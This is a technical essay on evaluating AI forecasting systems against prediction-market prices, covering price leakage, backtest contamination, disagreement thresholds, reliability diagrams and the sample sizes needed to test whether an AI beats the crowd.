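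Old prices are common in practice. ForecastBench's prompts, for example, show a price from ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus found that this older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 over 3,175 questions, compared with 0.0767 for the price on the due date. An AI that only looked up the current price would therefore score about 0.008 better than the price in its prompt. To gain as much by judgement, it would have to differ from the price in its prompt by about 9 points on every question and be exactly right each time.

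The opposite mistake is to compare an early forecast with a late price. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* treats a market's closing price as an upper bound on how well the crowd could forecast, because that price reflects news the AI never had. For a fair comparison, the study uses the last price before each model's training data ends.

The rule for choosing forecast dates can also reveal information about the outcome. For markets open longer than 91 days, *AIA Forecaster* takes its snapshots 1, 7, 30, 60 and 90 days before closing. But some markets close early because the event has happened, so these snapshot dates depend on a closing date that nobody could have known at the time. The paper reduces this leak by telling the AI only the closing date that the exchange first announced. Counting forward from the opening date avoids it.

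### Showing the price or hiding it

An evaluator can test a price-blind AI or a price-aware one, but must know which one it is testing. Suppose an AI's own forecasts have a slope of 0.34, as in the two-signal example, and the AI moves each one halfway to the price without the evaluator knowing. Every gap halves, so the slope on those questions doubles to 0.68. The adjusted forecasts are better than the price, but an evaluator who believes they are price-blind will conclude that the AI can beat the crowd without seeing the price, and will trust it too much on questions that have no price.

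Outright copying is easier to spot. Bastani and colleagues report that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and that it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus counted how often entries near the top of the ForecastBench leaderboard came within half a point of the market price. One anonymous entry did so 67% of the time, and several others did so between 41% and 58% of the time. He warns that this resemblance doesn't prove copying, since outside teams don't publish their prompts.

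A high correlation between the AI's forecasts and market prices is weak evidence when half the questions are nearly settled. Looking only at prices between 20% and 80% is more informative, as is checking whether the AI's forecasts are closest to the price from one particular day.

An AI that can search the web can find the market price even if the prompt leaves it out. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that human forecasts appear in both search results and training data, which makes claims to match human performance partly circular. FutureSearch's system uses six research agents for each question, one of which looks up prediction market prices. The rationale for its xAI forecast explains why the forecast is above "the market price of 50%", so the system had the price when it made the forecast.

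To hide market prices from its system, *AIA Forecaster* blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets. The system scored 0.085 on ForecastBench's market questions without the price and 0.075 with it. Blocking is imperfect because news articles also quote odds. An evaluator can log every page the AI opens and search the text for market names, then rerun a sample of questions with more sites blocked. If the AI's forecasts then fall further from market prices, it was probably reading those prices before.

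### Answers that leak into backtests

Waiting for events takes months, so many evaluators run backtests, in which an AI uses only information from before a cutoff date to forecast events that have already happened. If later information leaks in, the AI's apparent wins will be concentrated in the disagreement set, because an AI that has seen the outcome will depart from the old price and be right.

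Suppose a backtest has 1,000 questions, and the true probability and the market price are both 50% for each one. The AI agrees with the price on 930 of them. On another 50, it departs from the price by 25 points for no good reason. On the last 20, it finds the answer on a web page that was updated after the forecast date, so it correctly forecasts 0% or 100%. The slope is 0 on the 50 disagreements without leaks. Including the 20 leaked questions raises it to 0.62, and the AI seems to beat the market. But the leaks improve its average Brier score over all 1,000 questions by just 0.005.

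Something similar has happened in practice. *AIA Forecaster* reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 0.108 on the heavily traded markets, better than the market's 0.111. The report calls this performance a "mirage" because about 17% of the model's news searches returned information from after the cutoff, affecting 57% of the questions.

The report estimates that 1.65% of its main system's search results leaked. To check the effect, the team replaced the forecasts on the most suspect questions with 50%, and the average score changed by less than 1%. This suggests that leakage had little effect on the average score, but it doesn't show whether leakage affected the forecasts that disagreed with the consensus.

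Date filters on search engines don't reliably keep out later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, ran Google searches for 393 resolved questions, restricted to pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. One 2016 article was clean except for a sidebar that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023, which settled the question. On 93 questions with such leaks, a model's Brier score was 0.24 when it read only clean pages and 0.11 when it read the leaky ones.

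Paleka and colleagues describe leaks that no page filter can catch. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 still ranks the Wuhan Institute of Virology highly, because today's search rankings reflect what later became important. The choice of questions can also leak answers. If a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 appears in a backtest run in 2025, the answer has to be no, because the question couldn't have resolved yes before 2026.

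The model may also remember the outcome. Developers publish cutoff dates for training data, but Paleka and colleagues treat these as rough guides and suggest leaving a buffer of a few months. The buffer has to follow the latest cutoff among the models tested. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) leaves out the first half of 2025 and counts markets that resolved from 30 June onwards as new to the models, but it lists later cutoffs for three of the four Claude models tested. It also cites evidence that telling a model to forget later events doesn't work.

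Filters that inspect the text do better. *OracleProto* (2026) found leaks in 1.37% of 10,000 search results after filtering, but an AI reads many results per question, so even a 1% leak rate can spoil a larger share of the questions. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits an AI's rationale into separate claims and dates each one, which can also expose things the model remembered from training. For disagreements, it is safest to use questions that nobody can answer yet.

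### Points or log-odds

Moves from 0.50 to 0.60 and from 0.02 to 0.12 are both gaps of 10 percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by 1.5 (from 1:1 to 3:2) and the second by nearly 7 (from 1:49 to about 1:7). In log-odds, the gaps are 0.41 and 1.90.

If the AI is exactly right both times, it gains the same 0.01 in expected Brier score. But for a trader, a contract bought at 50 cents and worth 60 returns 20% on average, while one bought at 2 cents and worth 12 returns 500%. The second forecast also matters more to someone preparing for disasters.

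Log-odds turn small price differences near 0 and 1 into large gaps, though. Moving from 1 cent to 2 cents, the smallest step on many exchanges, changes the log-odds by 0.70, more than moving from 50 to 60 cents does. Le leaves out prices below 5 and above 95 cents for this reason. Since the slope and the Brier score both use points, it makes sense to define the disagreement set in points and to analyze large log-odds gaps on unlikely events separately.

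### Threshold and sign

Lee and colleagues counted a strong disagreement when Claude Opus 4.5's forecast was more than 20 points from the market price, which happened in 303 of 750 forecasts. With the same threshold, FutureSearch's February run had 5 disagreements in 153 questions. Much of the difference may be because FutureSearch's system had access to market opinion, while Lee and colleagues withheld prices. An evaluator can estimate how many disagreements a threshold will yield by running a small pilot while the outcomes are still unknown.

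The threshold should be the smallest gap that would change the user's decision, but it also has to exceed the variation between the AI's runs on the same question. FutureSearch's three runs on the xAI question gave 62%, 78% and 82%. Against a price of 50%, those are gaps of 12, 28 and 32 points, so with a 20-point threshold, whether the question counts as a disagreement depends on which run is used. The evaluator therefore also has to fix the number of runs and how to combine them.

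Positive and negative gaps need separate results, but the sign of a gap depends on how the question is worded. In FutureSearch's list of its 30 largest gaps, the same view appears as −9 on whether Trump would buy part of Greenland before 2027 and as +9 on a contract that pays if the US acquires none of it. One solution is to reword every question so that "yes" means a change from the status quo.

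All of this has to be done before the outcomes are known. With four thresholds and a choice of positive gaps, negative gaps or both, there are twelve possible analyses. If the AI had no edge and the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% significance test would be 46%. The analyses overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

### One event counted many times

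Lee and colleagues took five snapshots of each market, so their 303 strong disagreements come from at most 150 markets. If the AI's forecast stays 30 points above the market price for three months and the event happens, the AI has been right only once, even if several snapshots captured the disagreement.

Different questions can also depend on the same event. Five of FutureSearch's 30 largest gaps are on questions about Greenland, and in all five the AI thought an American takeover less likely than traders did. Three more are on questions about one Senate race in Texas. Paleka and colleagues note that one presidential election can settle many political and economic questions, so an AI that bets on one candidate may score very well or very badly by luck. They recommend running several backtests with different starting dates.

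The evaluator should give every question an event label before seeing outcomes, and choose one snapshot per market for the main result. The other snapshots can show how gaps between the AI and the consensus change over time, but any significance test has to account for repeated snapshots of the same market.

### Why the largest gaps disappoint

Looking only at the biggest disagreements among hundreds of markets can mislead. Suppose there are 1,000 markets. The price is 10 points too low in 100 of them, 10 points too high in another 100 and correct in the rest. The AI gives the true chance in 800 markets, but is 20 points too high in 100 and 20 points too low in 100. Its mistakes are unrelated to the market's.

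| Size of gap (points) | Markets | Average error in the price, in the direction of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 0 |
| 10 | 180 | 7.8 |
| 20 | 160 | 0 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 |

The 180 largest gaps between the AI's forecast and the market price average 21 points, but only about 1 point of that is a real error in the price. The 10-point gaps mostly reflect real price errors. Neither side is biased, but a large gap usually requires a large mistake by one of them, and here the AI makes the larger mistakes. If the market made them, the largest gaps would be the best guide to errors in the price. An AI that is calibrated given the price avoids this problem because it has already shrunk its large departures from the price.

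Some of FutureSearch's largest gaps look like this. The largest, +39 points, was on whether SpaceX would make more than 12 launches in February, with two days of the month left. Traders could count the launches, and it's hard to see what information the AI had that they lacked. The second largest, −31 points, was on whether the US would take control of any part of Greenland "before January 2027", which traders put at 41%. A contract with almost the same title, "before 2027", was at 15%, so either the rules differed or one of the prices was badly off. FutureSearch says it doesn't take such forecasts at face value and reads the research behind them, which is a reasonable way to use the list. Using a list of top gaps to test calibration requires fixing the cutoff in advance and scoring every case, as with any other set of disagreements.

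### A protocol to write down in advance

An evaluator can settle these choices in a page or two, and should date and publish it before the first question resolves.

1. Name the consensus: which exchange or crowd, the midpoint or median, the minimum volume and the widest acceptable spread. Exclude questions without a valid price.
2. Give the AI the full rules of each contract.
3. Record the price when the AI finishes its forecast, on dates counted forward from the market's opening.
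4. State whether the AI is price-blind or price-aware, which sites are off limits and how to check for copying.
5. Fix the model version, the number of runs and the way of combining them.
6. Use unresolved questions. In a backtest, use only events after the latest model's release, search a frozen archive of web pages and audit every large gap for leaks.
7. Define the gap in percentage points, from both the raw price and a price corrected with earlier data.
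8. Set one main threshold, and word the questions so that the sign has a consistent meaning.
9. Label linked questions and choose the snapshot that counts.
10. Score every question past the threshold, including those where the AI's reasoning later looks foolish.

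## Drawing reliability diagrams for the disagreements

Once the questions resolve, the evaluator has the AI's forecast, the consensus at the same moment and the outcome for each one. An ordinary reliability diagram leaves out the consensus, so the evaluator first sorts the questions by the gap between the AI's forecast and the consensus.

### Three diagrams instead of one

Suppose the threshold is 20 points. The evaluator makes one pile of the questions on which the AI is more than 20 points above the consensus, another of those on which it is more than 20 points below, and a third of everything in between. Each pile gets its own reliability diagram. For the 1,000 questions in the two-signal example, these are the points to plot:

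| Diagram | Questions | AI's forecast | Average consensus | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 500 | 30% | 43% | 30% |
| All questions | 500 | 70% | 57% | 70% |
| AI well above | 190 | 70% | 20% | 37% |
| AI well below | 190 | 30% | 80% | 63% |
| AI close | 310 | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| AI close | 310 | 70% | 80% | 90% |

With all the questions in one diagram, both points lie exactly on the diagonal, but after the split no point does. The "well above" diagram has a single point at (0.7, 0.37), far below the diagonal, and the "well below" diagram has one at (0.3, 0.63), equally far above it. Where the AI is close to the crowd, its forecasts are too cautious.

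A point below the diagonal in the "well above" diagram means that events happened less often than the AI forecast, which is normal for a price-blind AI. The size of the shortfall is more informative, and it is easier to judge if a short dash directly above or below each point marks the average consensus. At 0.70 on the horizontal axis, the dash is at 0.20, the diagonal is at 0.70 and the point is at 0.37, so the observed frequency was about a third of the way from the consensus to the AI's forecast. A point below the dash would mean that the AI was wrong even about the direction of the consensus's error.

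### The gap diagram

The gap diagram shows this comparison directly. Its horizontal axis is the gap, p − q, and its vertical axis is the outcome minus the consensus, y − q. One question is too little to judge calibration by, because its vertical value can only be one of two numbers. If the consensus is 20%, the value is +80 points if the event happens and −20 if it doesn't. The evaluator therefore averages over questions with similar gaps. The 1,000 questions give four points: (−50, −17), (−10, +10), (+10, −10) and (+50, +17).

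Three reference lines through the origin mark the slopes described earlier. Points on the flat line mean the consensus is right on average, and points on the diagonal mean the AI is. If the points fall on the half-slope line, the two have the same Brier score.

In the example, the outer points are at 17, below the half-slope line at 25. The AI's forecasts contain information that the crowd's lack, but the crowd's forecasts are still the better guide on those questions. The inner points are on the wrong side of zero because, as explained earlier, the AI's more cautious forecast supports the crowd's view.

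The points may also follow a line that misses the origin. If they all sit 5 percentage points too high, the consensus is too low whatever the AI forecasts, so the evaluator should fit an intercept as well as a slope. Economists have used a similar regression since 1969, when Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed regressing outcomes on forecasts and testing whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, show that a forecaster can fail this test and still be better than one that passes. They compared two models that forecast the daily variance of S&P 500 futures. The one that used intraday prices had the better score (1.775 against 2.522, where lower is better) but clearly failed the test, while the cruder one passed. A slope other than 1 is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer the consensus.

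The vertical axis has to subtract the consensus because large gaps between an AI and a market could mark hard questions, which would distort a simpler plot of the AI's error against the size of the gap. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) shows this problem using disagreement among several AI advisers that predict market returns. Their average error was 10.3 points when they agreed most and 21.1 when they agreed least. This doesn't show that agreement is a sign of reliability, because a forecast of no change had errors of 9.9 and 21.2 points on the same cases. The advisers disagreed when prices were about to move a lot, and those cases were harder for any forecaster.

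The gap diagram can also hide errors. The AI in the earlier example gives 60% when the market gives 40%, and 80% when the market gives 60%, and 70% of the events happen in both cases. All these questions have a gap of 20 points, so the gap diagram averages them into one point exactly on the diagonal. The "well above" diagram separates them into (0.6, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.7), where the errors are obvious, so it's worth drawing both diagrams.

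### When bins have few cases

Most disagreement sets are much smaller than 380 questions. Suppose there are 50, with the AI above the consensus on 25 and below it on 25. If the evaluator splits each group into ten bins, every bin has two or three questions, and the share that resolved yes can only be 0, 33, 50, 67 or 100%. When the true rate is near 50%, the standard error of that share is 22 points for a bin of five questions and still 10 points for a bin of 25.

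*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of AI forecasters on prediction markets, points out that an AI rarely gives exactly the same probability twice, so some grouping is unavoidable. Strähl and Ziegel suggest checking cross-calibration by sorting cases into bins according to every forecaster's prediction, but they say the number of bins must be small relative to the number of cases. With 50 cases, three ranges for the AI and three for the market make nine bins, which average between five and six cases each. One bin for each direction of disagreement is about all the data can support.

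Smoothing removes the need for bins, but it still requires choosing how many neighboring forecasts to average together. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) draws reliability diagrams for language models using a moving weighted average with a fixed width of 0.05, and makes the line thicker where there are more data. If 25 forecasts are spread over a range of 50 percentage points, a window this narrow effectively averages fewer than ten of them at a time. A wider window would include more forecasts but blur real differences.

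### Isotonic diagrams

Dimitriadis and colleagues derive the bins from the data. Their method, CORP, assumes only that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often as events with lower ones. It uses isotonic regression to find the non-decreasing curve that best fits the outcomes. The algorithm sorts the forecasts and starts with each outcome as its own estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, the algorithm pools the two and replaces them with their average, and it repeats this until the estimates no longer decrease anywhere.

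Here are ten forecasts from a "well above" pile:

| Forecast | 35% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted rate | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% | 50% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 100% |

The event at 40% happened and the one at 45% didn't, so the algorithm pools them at 50%. The event at 50% didn't happen either, so all three pool at 33%. The events at 55% and 60% pool at 50% for the same reason as the first pair. At 80%, the algorithm has to go back more than one step. Pooling 75% with 80% gives an average of 50%, which is lower than the 100% at 65%, so all three pool at 67%.

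The CORP diagram plots the fitted rate against the forecast. Each flat stretch is a bin, and its height is the share of events in that bin that happened. In 86 days of rain forecasts for Niamey, the method put every forecast between 40% and 81% from a leading European weather model into a single bin, and it rained on 48% of those days.

The fitted rates also give a version of Murphy's split. The ten forecasts have a Brier score of 0.233. Replacing them with the fitted rates lowers it to 0.183, so the miscalibration term is 0.050. The discrimination term, which corresponds to resolution, is 0.067, the difference between 0.183 and the 0.25 that always forecasting the base rate of 50% would score. Neither term means much with ten forecasts, and the fitted 100% at the right depends on a single event.

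Researchers disagree about how far to trust the CORP curve with 50 cases. In simulations, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that CORP had smaller errors than binning at every sample size they tried, and *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) still recommends it. Dimitriadis and Puke prefer a straight line because isotonic fits like CORP's tend to overfit. Both can be right, since CORP can be better than binning and still too flexible for a small sample. When almost every forecast is different, CORP's error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes eight times as many questions. For 50 disagreements, the straight line is the better source for a single number, and the CORP curve is useful for checking whether the line misses a large bend.

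CORP also requires a separate diagram for each direction. If the evaluator put all 380 disagreements from the example in one diagram, the points would be (0.3, 0.63) and (0.7, 0.37), and the line between them would slope downwards. The algorithm would pool them into a flat line at 50%. A flat line normally means that the forecasts are unrelated to how often the events happen, but here the events with lower forecasts happen more often.

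The same algorithm works for the gap diagram, even though outcome minus consensus isn't always 0 or 1. In *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, Gneiting and Resin (2021) extend CORP to outcomes that can be any number. They call a forecast conditionally calibrated for a quantity, such as the mean, if the actual mean matches the stated mean among all cases with the same stated mean. For the gap diagram, this means that when the gap is 20 points, for example, outcomes exceed the consensus by 20 points on average. The AI with the 60% and 80% forecasts meets this condition, which is weaker than cross-calibration because it doesn't have to hold for each pair of forecasts.

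### Cumulative differences

*Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) recommends a plot that needs no bins, no smoothing and no assumption about the curve's shape. The evaluator sorts the questions from lowest forecast to highest, keeps a running total of outcome minus forecast, and divides it by the total number of questions. The graph shows the result against the share of questions covered so far.

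The slope of this graph shows how well calibrated the forecasts are. Over any stretch, it equals the average amount by which outcomes exceeded forecasts. A calibrated forecaster's graph stays roughly flat, and a stretch with a slope of −0.2 means that those forecasts were 20 percentage points too high on average. The height at any point only reflects the differences accumulated so far.

For the 380 disagreements, the graph rises with a slope of 0.33 through the forecasts of 30%, reaches 0.166 halfway, then falls back to zero through the forecasts of 70%. Its final height is the AI's average error, which is zero because the errors in the two directions cancel, but the peak shows that there were errors.

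To judge whether a peak is more than luck, the evaluator compares it with the standard deviation of the final total for a calibrated forecaster. This standard deviation is √(Σp(1 − p)) / n, where n is the number of questions, and it is 0.024 in the example. A calibrated forecaster's graph is about 1.25 standard deviations from zero at its farthest point, on average, while the peak in the example is seven standard deviations from zero.

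With 50 questions the standard deviation can be as high as 0.071, so a calibrated forecaster's graph may well move 0.09 away from zero. If the AI is 20 points too high on all 50 questions, the graph ends near −0.20, which luck alone would rarely produce. If it is 20 points too high on half of them and right on the rest, the graph reaches only about −0.10, which is hard to distinguish from luck.

An AI that is overconfident everywhere will also look badly calibrated on its disagreements, even if it is no worse there. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (Tygert, 2020) separates the two cases by changing what the running total subtracts from each outcome. It replaces the forecast with the average outcome of all questions with similar forecasts, including those outside the subset. A slope then means that disagreements turn out differently from other questions with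 the same stated probability. In one of Tygert's simulations, a subgroup of 5,000 cases out of 50,000 differed from the rest in a narrow range of probabilities around 25%. Diagrams with ten bins blurred the difference, and one with 50 equally filled bins showed it along with many random zigzags, while the cumulative graph showed it clearly.

*A graphical method of cumulative differences between two subpopulations* (2021) compares two subgroups directly. Here, the subgroups would be the questions where the AI's forecast is above the consensus and those where it is below. The graph should be flat if the consensus adds nothing to the AI's forecasts. The comparison only works where the AI gives similar probabilities in both groups.

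### Honest uncertainty bands

A reliability diagram can include two kinds of band. A consistency band surrounds the diagonal and shows how far a calibrated forecaster's curve could stray by chance. To draw one, the evaluator treats the AI's forecasts as the true probabilities, simulates outcomes a few thousand times, refits the curve each time and, at each forecast value, marks the range that contains 90% of the curves. A confidence band surrounds the fitted curve and shows which true rates are compatible with the data.

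A confidence band that covers the true curve with a stated probability at each point is less likely to cover the whole curve, which could fall outside the band at any point. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, construct a band that covers the entire curve with a stated probability, as long as the curve never decreases. They calculate exact binomial limits for every run of neighbouring forecasts, correct them for the number of runs, and keep the tightest limits. They say that a usefully narrow band requires at least 5,000 cases.

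With 50 different forecasts, the correction is large. Even if none of the ten events with the lowest forecasts happened, those ten outcomes would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 66% at the lowest of those forecasts. An ordinary exact 95% interval for a single group of ten that the evaluator chose in advance would have an upper limit of 31%.

With 50 disagreements, the most informative diagram the data can support has two points, each with an exact binomial interval. One point covers the questions where the AI's forecast is above the market's, and the other covers those where it is below. Suppose the AI gives about 70% and the market about 20% on 25 questions, and nine of the events happen. That is 36%, with an interval from 18% to 57%. The AI's 70% therefore can't be taken at face value, but the result is still consistent with the market's 20%.

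The band supports the claim that the AI is calibrated only if all of it lies within some tolerance of the diagonal, such as 5 percentage points. Including the diagonal isn't enough, because a wide band can do that even if the AI is poorly calibrated. All these methods also assume that the questions are independent, so the evaluator should count questions that depend on the same event as one.

### Common misreadings

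**Comparing calibration errors from sets of different sizes.** The expected calibration error is biased upwards in small samples, because chance moves bins off the diagonal and every deviation adds to the error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated AI makes forecasts that are all close to 50%, and they are sorted into ten bins with equal numbers of questions. Its measured error will average about 4 points on a set of 1,000 questions and about 19 points on a set of 50 disagreements. An evaluator who compared the two would conclude that the AI is far worse calibrated on its disagreements, even though only the number of questions differs.

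In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues simulated a million samples of 200 cases each from a perfectly calibrated model, and the standard measure with 15 bins systematically gave large errors. They found less bias when every bin held the same number of cases, and less still with a version of the measure that estimates the bias and subtracts it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) also finds that subtracting the bias helps most when there are many bins or few cases. A simple check is to draw random sets of 50 from the questions on which the AI and the consensus agree, and measure their calibration error with the same bins.

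**Choosing bins after seeing the results.** The ten forecasts in the isotonic example have a calibration error of 9.5 points with two equal bins and 26.5 points with five. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues warn that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", intentionally or not. The evaluator should choose the bins before seeing the results, when setting the threshold, or use a method without bins.

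**Dropping the sign of the gap.** On the 380 disagreements, the AI's average forecast is 50% and half of the events happen, so a summary that ignores direction shows no error. If there are too few cases to analyze the two directions separately, the evaluator can reverse the signs of both coordinates on the gap diagram wherever the AI's forecast is below the consensus. The 380 questions then become one point at (50, 17), which still shows that outcomes went, on average, a third of the way from the consensus to the AI's forecasts. Combining the directions hides any difference between upward and downward disagreements.

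**Grouping by outcome.** Grouping forecasts by what happened can make even an ideal forecaster look bad. Journalists do this when they look for the economists who predicted a financial crisis. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show why this rewards the wrong people. They compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who adds 2.5 to every ideal forecast. The extremist's mean squared error was ten times larger over all cases (6.96 against 0.67) but smaller on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12). A list of "times the AI saw it coming and the market didn't" has the same problem. Grouping by the forecaster's own forecasts is safe, because a calibrated forecaster stays calibrated within such groups. Grouping by the gap between the forecast and the consensus is also fair, because both are known before the outcome, but only a forecaster who is calibrated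 given the consensus will stay calibrated within those groups.

**Grouping by a later price** is a milder form of the same mistake, because later prices contain news about the outcome. In the example, the AI gives 70% and the crowd gives 20% on 190 questions, and 70 of the events happen. Suppose that a month later the crowd has moved to 60% on half of those questions and 14% on the rest. If the evaluator keeps only the questions where the crowd moved strongly towards the AI, 60% of the events happen, which is close to the AI's forecast. If he keeps only the questions where the gap stayed large, 14% happen, which is far below it. The correct figure for the AI's original disagreements is still 37%, the rate across all 190 questions.

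## How many disagreements a test needs

Fifty disagreements of 20 percentage points each are enough to distinguish an AI whose departures from the consensus are right on average from one whose departures mean nothing. Showing that an AI beats the consensus takes about 155 disagreements of that size, or nearly 2,500 if the gaps are only 5 points.

Small tests often miss real differences between forecasters. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulates a perfect forecaster competing against a noisy one. In one case, the perfect forecaster came out significantly better less than half the time, even with 100 questions.

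### The sample-size formula

Power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size when that effect exists. Evaluators usually plan for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Suppose the consensus gives 40% and the AI gives 60%, a gap of 20 points. If the event happens, the outcome is 60 points above the consensus, or 3 times the gap. If it doesn't, the outcome is 40 points below, or −2 times the gap. Each such question therefore gives a slope estimate of either 3 or −2. The slopes that matter lie between 0 and 1, so only the average of many estimates is informative. When all the gaps are the same size, this average is the least-squares slope.

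The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.25, which it reaches when the true chance is 50%. With n questions and gaps of size d, the standard error of the slope is therefore at most

√(0.25 / (n × d²)) = 0.5 / (d × √n).

To reject a slope of 0 at the 5% level (one-sided), the estimate has to be at least 1.645 standard errors above 0. For this to happen 80% of the time when the true slope is 1, the true slope has to be another 0.842 standard errors higher. So 1 must equal 2.487 standard errors, which gives

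n = 2.487² × 0.25 / d² ≈ 1.55 / d².

Telling a slope of 1 from 0.5, or 0.5 from 0, takes four times as many cases as telling 1 from 0, because the difference is half as large.

| Size of gap | Disagreements to tell 1 from 0 | Disagreements to tell 1 from 0.5, or 0.5 from 0 | Benchmark size for 1 from 0 | Benchmark size for the half-steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 618 | 2,473 | 6,180 | 24,730 |
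| 10 points | 155 | 618 | 1,550 | 6,180 |
| 15 points | 69 | 275 | 690 | 2,750 |
| 20 points | 39 | 155 | 390 | 1,550 |

The bottom-left figure is easy to check by counting. Of 39 events that the consensus puts at 40% and the AI at 60%, about 16 should happen if the consensus is right and about 23 if the AI is. Luck typically moves the count by 3 either way, so the two cases can be distinguished, but only narrowly.

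The last two columns assume that one question in ten is a disagreement of the size shown. That rate is probably too high for the lower rows, because large gaps are rarer than small ones. At the rate in FutureSearch's February run, about 3%, it would take about 1,200 questions to find 39 disagreements of 20 points and about 4,700 to find 155.

Real gaps vary in size, but the standard error depends only on the sum of their squares. That sum has to reach 1.55 to tell a slope of 1 from 0, and 6.2 to tell apart slopes that are 0.5 apart. A 20-point gap adds 0.04 to the sum, as much as four 10-point gaps. An evaluator can calculate the sum before any question resolves and know whether the test is worth running.

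The table overstates how many disagreements a test needs when the events are unlikely. If the true chance is about 10%, the variance is 0.09 instead of 0.25, and a test of 10-point disagreements needs 56 cases instead of 155. But only five or six of those 56 events would happen, which is too few for the normal approximation behind the formula, so the evaluator should simulate the test instead. A two-sided test needs about 27% more cases than a one-sided one.

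Running the AI more times on each question doesn't make up for having too few disagreements. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with 198 exam-style questions, where asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. That works because much of the noise comes from variation in the models' answers. In forecasting, most of the noise comes from how the events turn out, and each event happens only once.

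### The score edge is a half-slope test

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive a sample size for the score edge. With p for the AI's forecast, q for the consensus and y for the outcome, the edge on one question is

(q − y)² − (p − y)² = q² − p² + 2y(p − q).

Only y is random, so if the true chance is t, the variance of the edge is 4t(1 − t)(p − q)². To detect an average edge of α, with the same 5% level and 80% power, the test needs

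n = (2.487 / α)² × 4t(1 − t) × average squared gap.

If the true chance is 50% and the forecaster and the consensus differ by 15 points, a test needs about 350 questions to detect an edge of 0.02 and about 1,400 to detect an edge of 0.01.

These numbers are much larger than the 69 in the table for gaps of 15 points because their test compares the AI with a slope of 0.5, where it has no edge, rather than with a slope of 0. By the identity given earlier, the edge is (2 × slope − 1) times the average squared gap, so with 15-point gaps an edge of 0.02 means a slope of 0.94. By the slope formula, telling 0.94 from 0.5 takes 348 cases, which matches their calculation. For an AI with a slope of 1, the edge is 0.0225 and the test takes 275 cases, the figure in the table.

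Their figures assume a gap of 15 points, which makes them misleading for much larger or smaller edges. They list 56 questions for an edge of 0.05, but with 15-point gaps, that edge would require outcomes to differ from the consensus by an average of 24 points, further than the AI predicted. A calibrated AI would need gaps of about 22 points for that edge, and confirming it would take 124 questions. For an edge of 0.005 they list 5,567 questions, which is correct if the AI has 15-point gaps and a slope of 0.61. An AI with the same edge but smaller gaps and a slope of 1 would need far fewer.

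Their own data suggest that the smaller gaps are more realistic. Over about 350 questions, the standard error of the best-scoring AI's edge was 0.0036, which implies typical gaps of 7 or 8 points if the questions are independent. With gaps of 7.5 points, an AI with a slope of 1 has an edge of 0.0056, and confirming it takes about 1,100 questions.

The same data show why the scores should be compared question by question, as Miller recommends. The standard error of that AI's Brier score was 0.0099 and the market's was 0.0102. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give their difference a standard error of 0.014, about four times the actual figure, and the test would need about 16 times as many questions.

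Nechepurenko and Shuvalov propose scoring only the markets where the AI meaningfully disagrees with the crowd. By their formula, the standard error grows in proportion to the gap between the AI and the market, though they argue that it shrinks. Large gaps still help because the edge grows faster, with the square of the gap. Dropping the agreements from an existing dataset adds almost no power, so the evaluator has to collect more questions with large gaps. If 900 questions have gaps of 1 percentage point and 100 have gaps of 20, the squared gaps sum to 4.09, of which the 100 large gaps supply 4.00.

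### Linked questions count for less

All these figures assume independent questions. If they are linked, the evaluator can divide the number of questions by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of questions in each linked group and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0, every question counts in full. With ρ at 1, each group counts as a single question.

The correction is often large. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI coding tools, ran each of its 36 tasks 13 times and found design effects between 2.4 and 12.4. Its original power calculation no longer applied because it had treated the runs as independent. According to the study, raising the power would have required more tasks rather than more runs. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found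 that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to losing eight-ninths of the questions.

Repeated snapshots of one market are an extreme case of correlated disagreements. Suppose that the 303 strong disagreements Lee and colleagues found came from about 100 markets, with three each, and that ρ was 0.8. The design effect would be 2.6, so the 303 cases would provide about as much information as 117 independent ones. With disagreements of 20 points, that is more than enough to distinguish a slope of 1 from a slope of 0, but not enough to distinguish it from a slope of 0.5.

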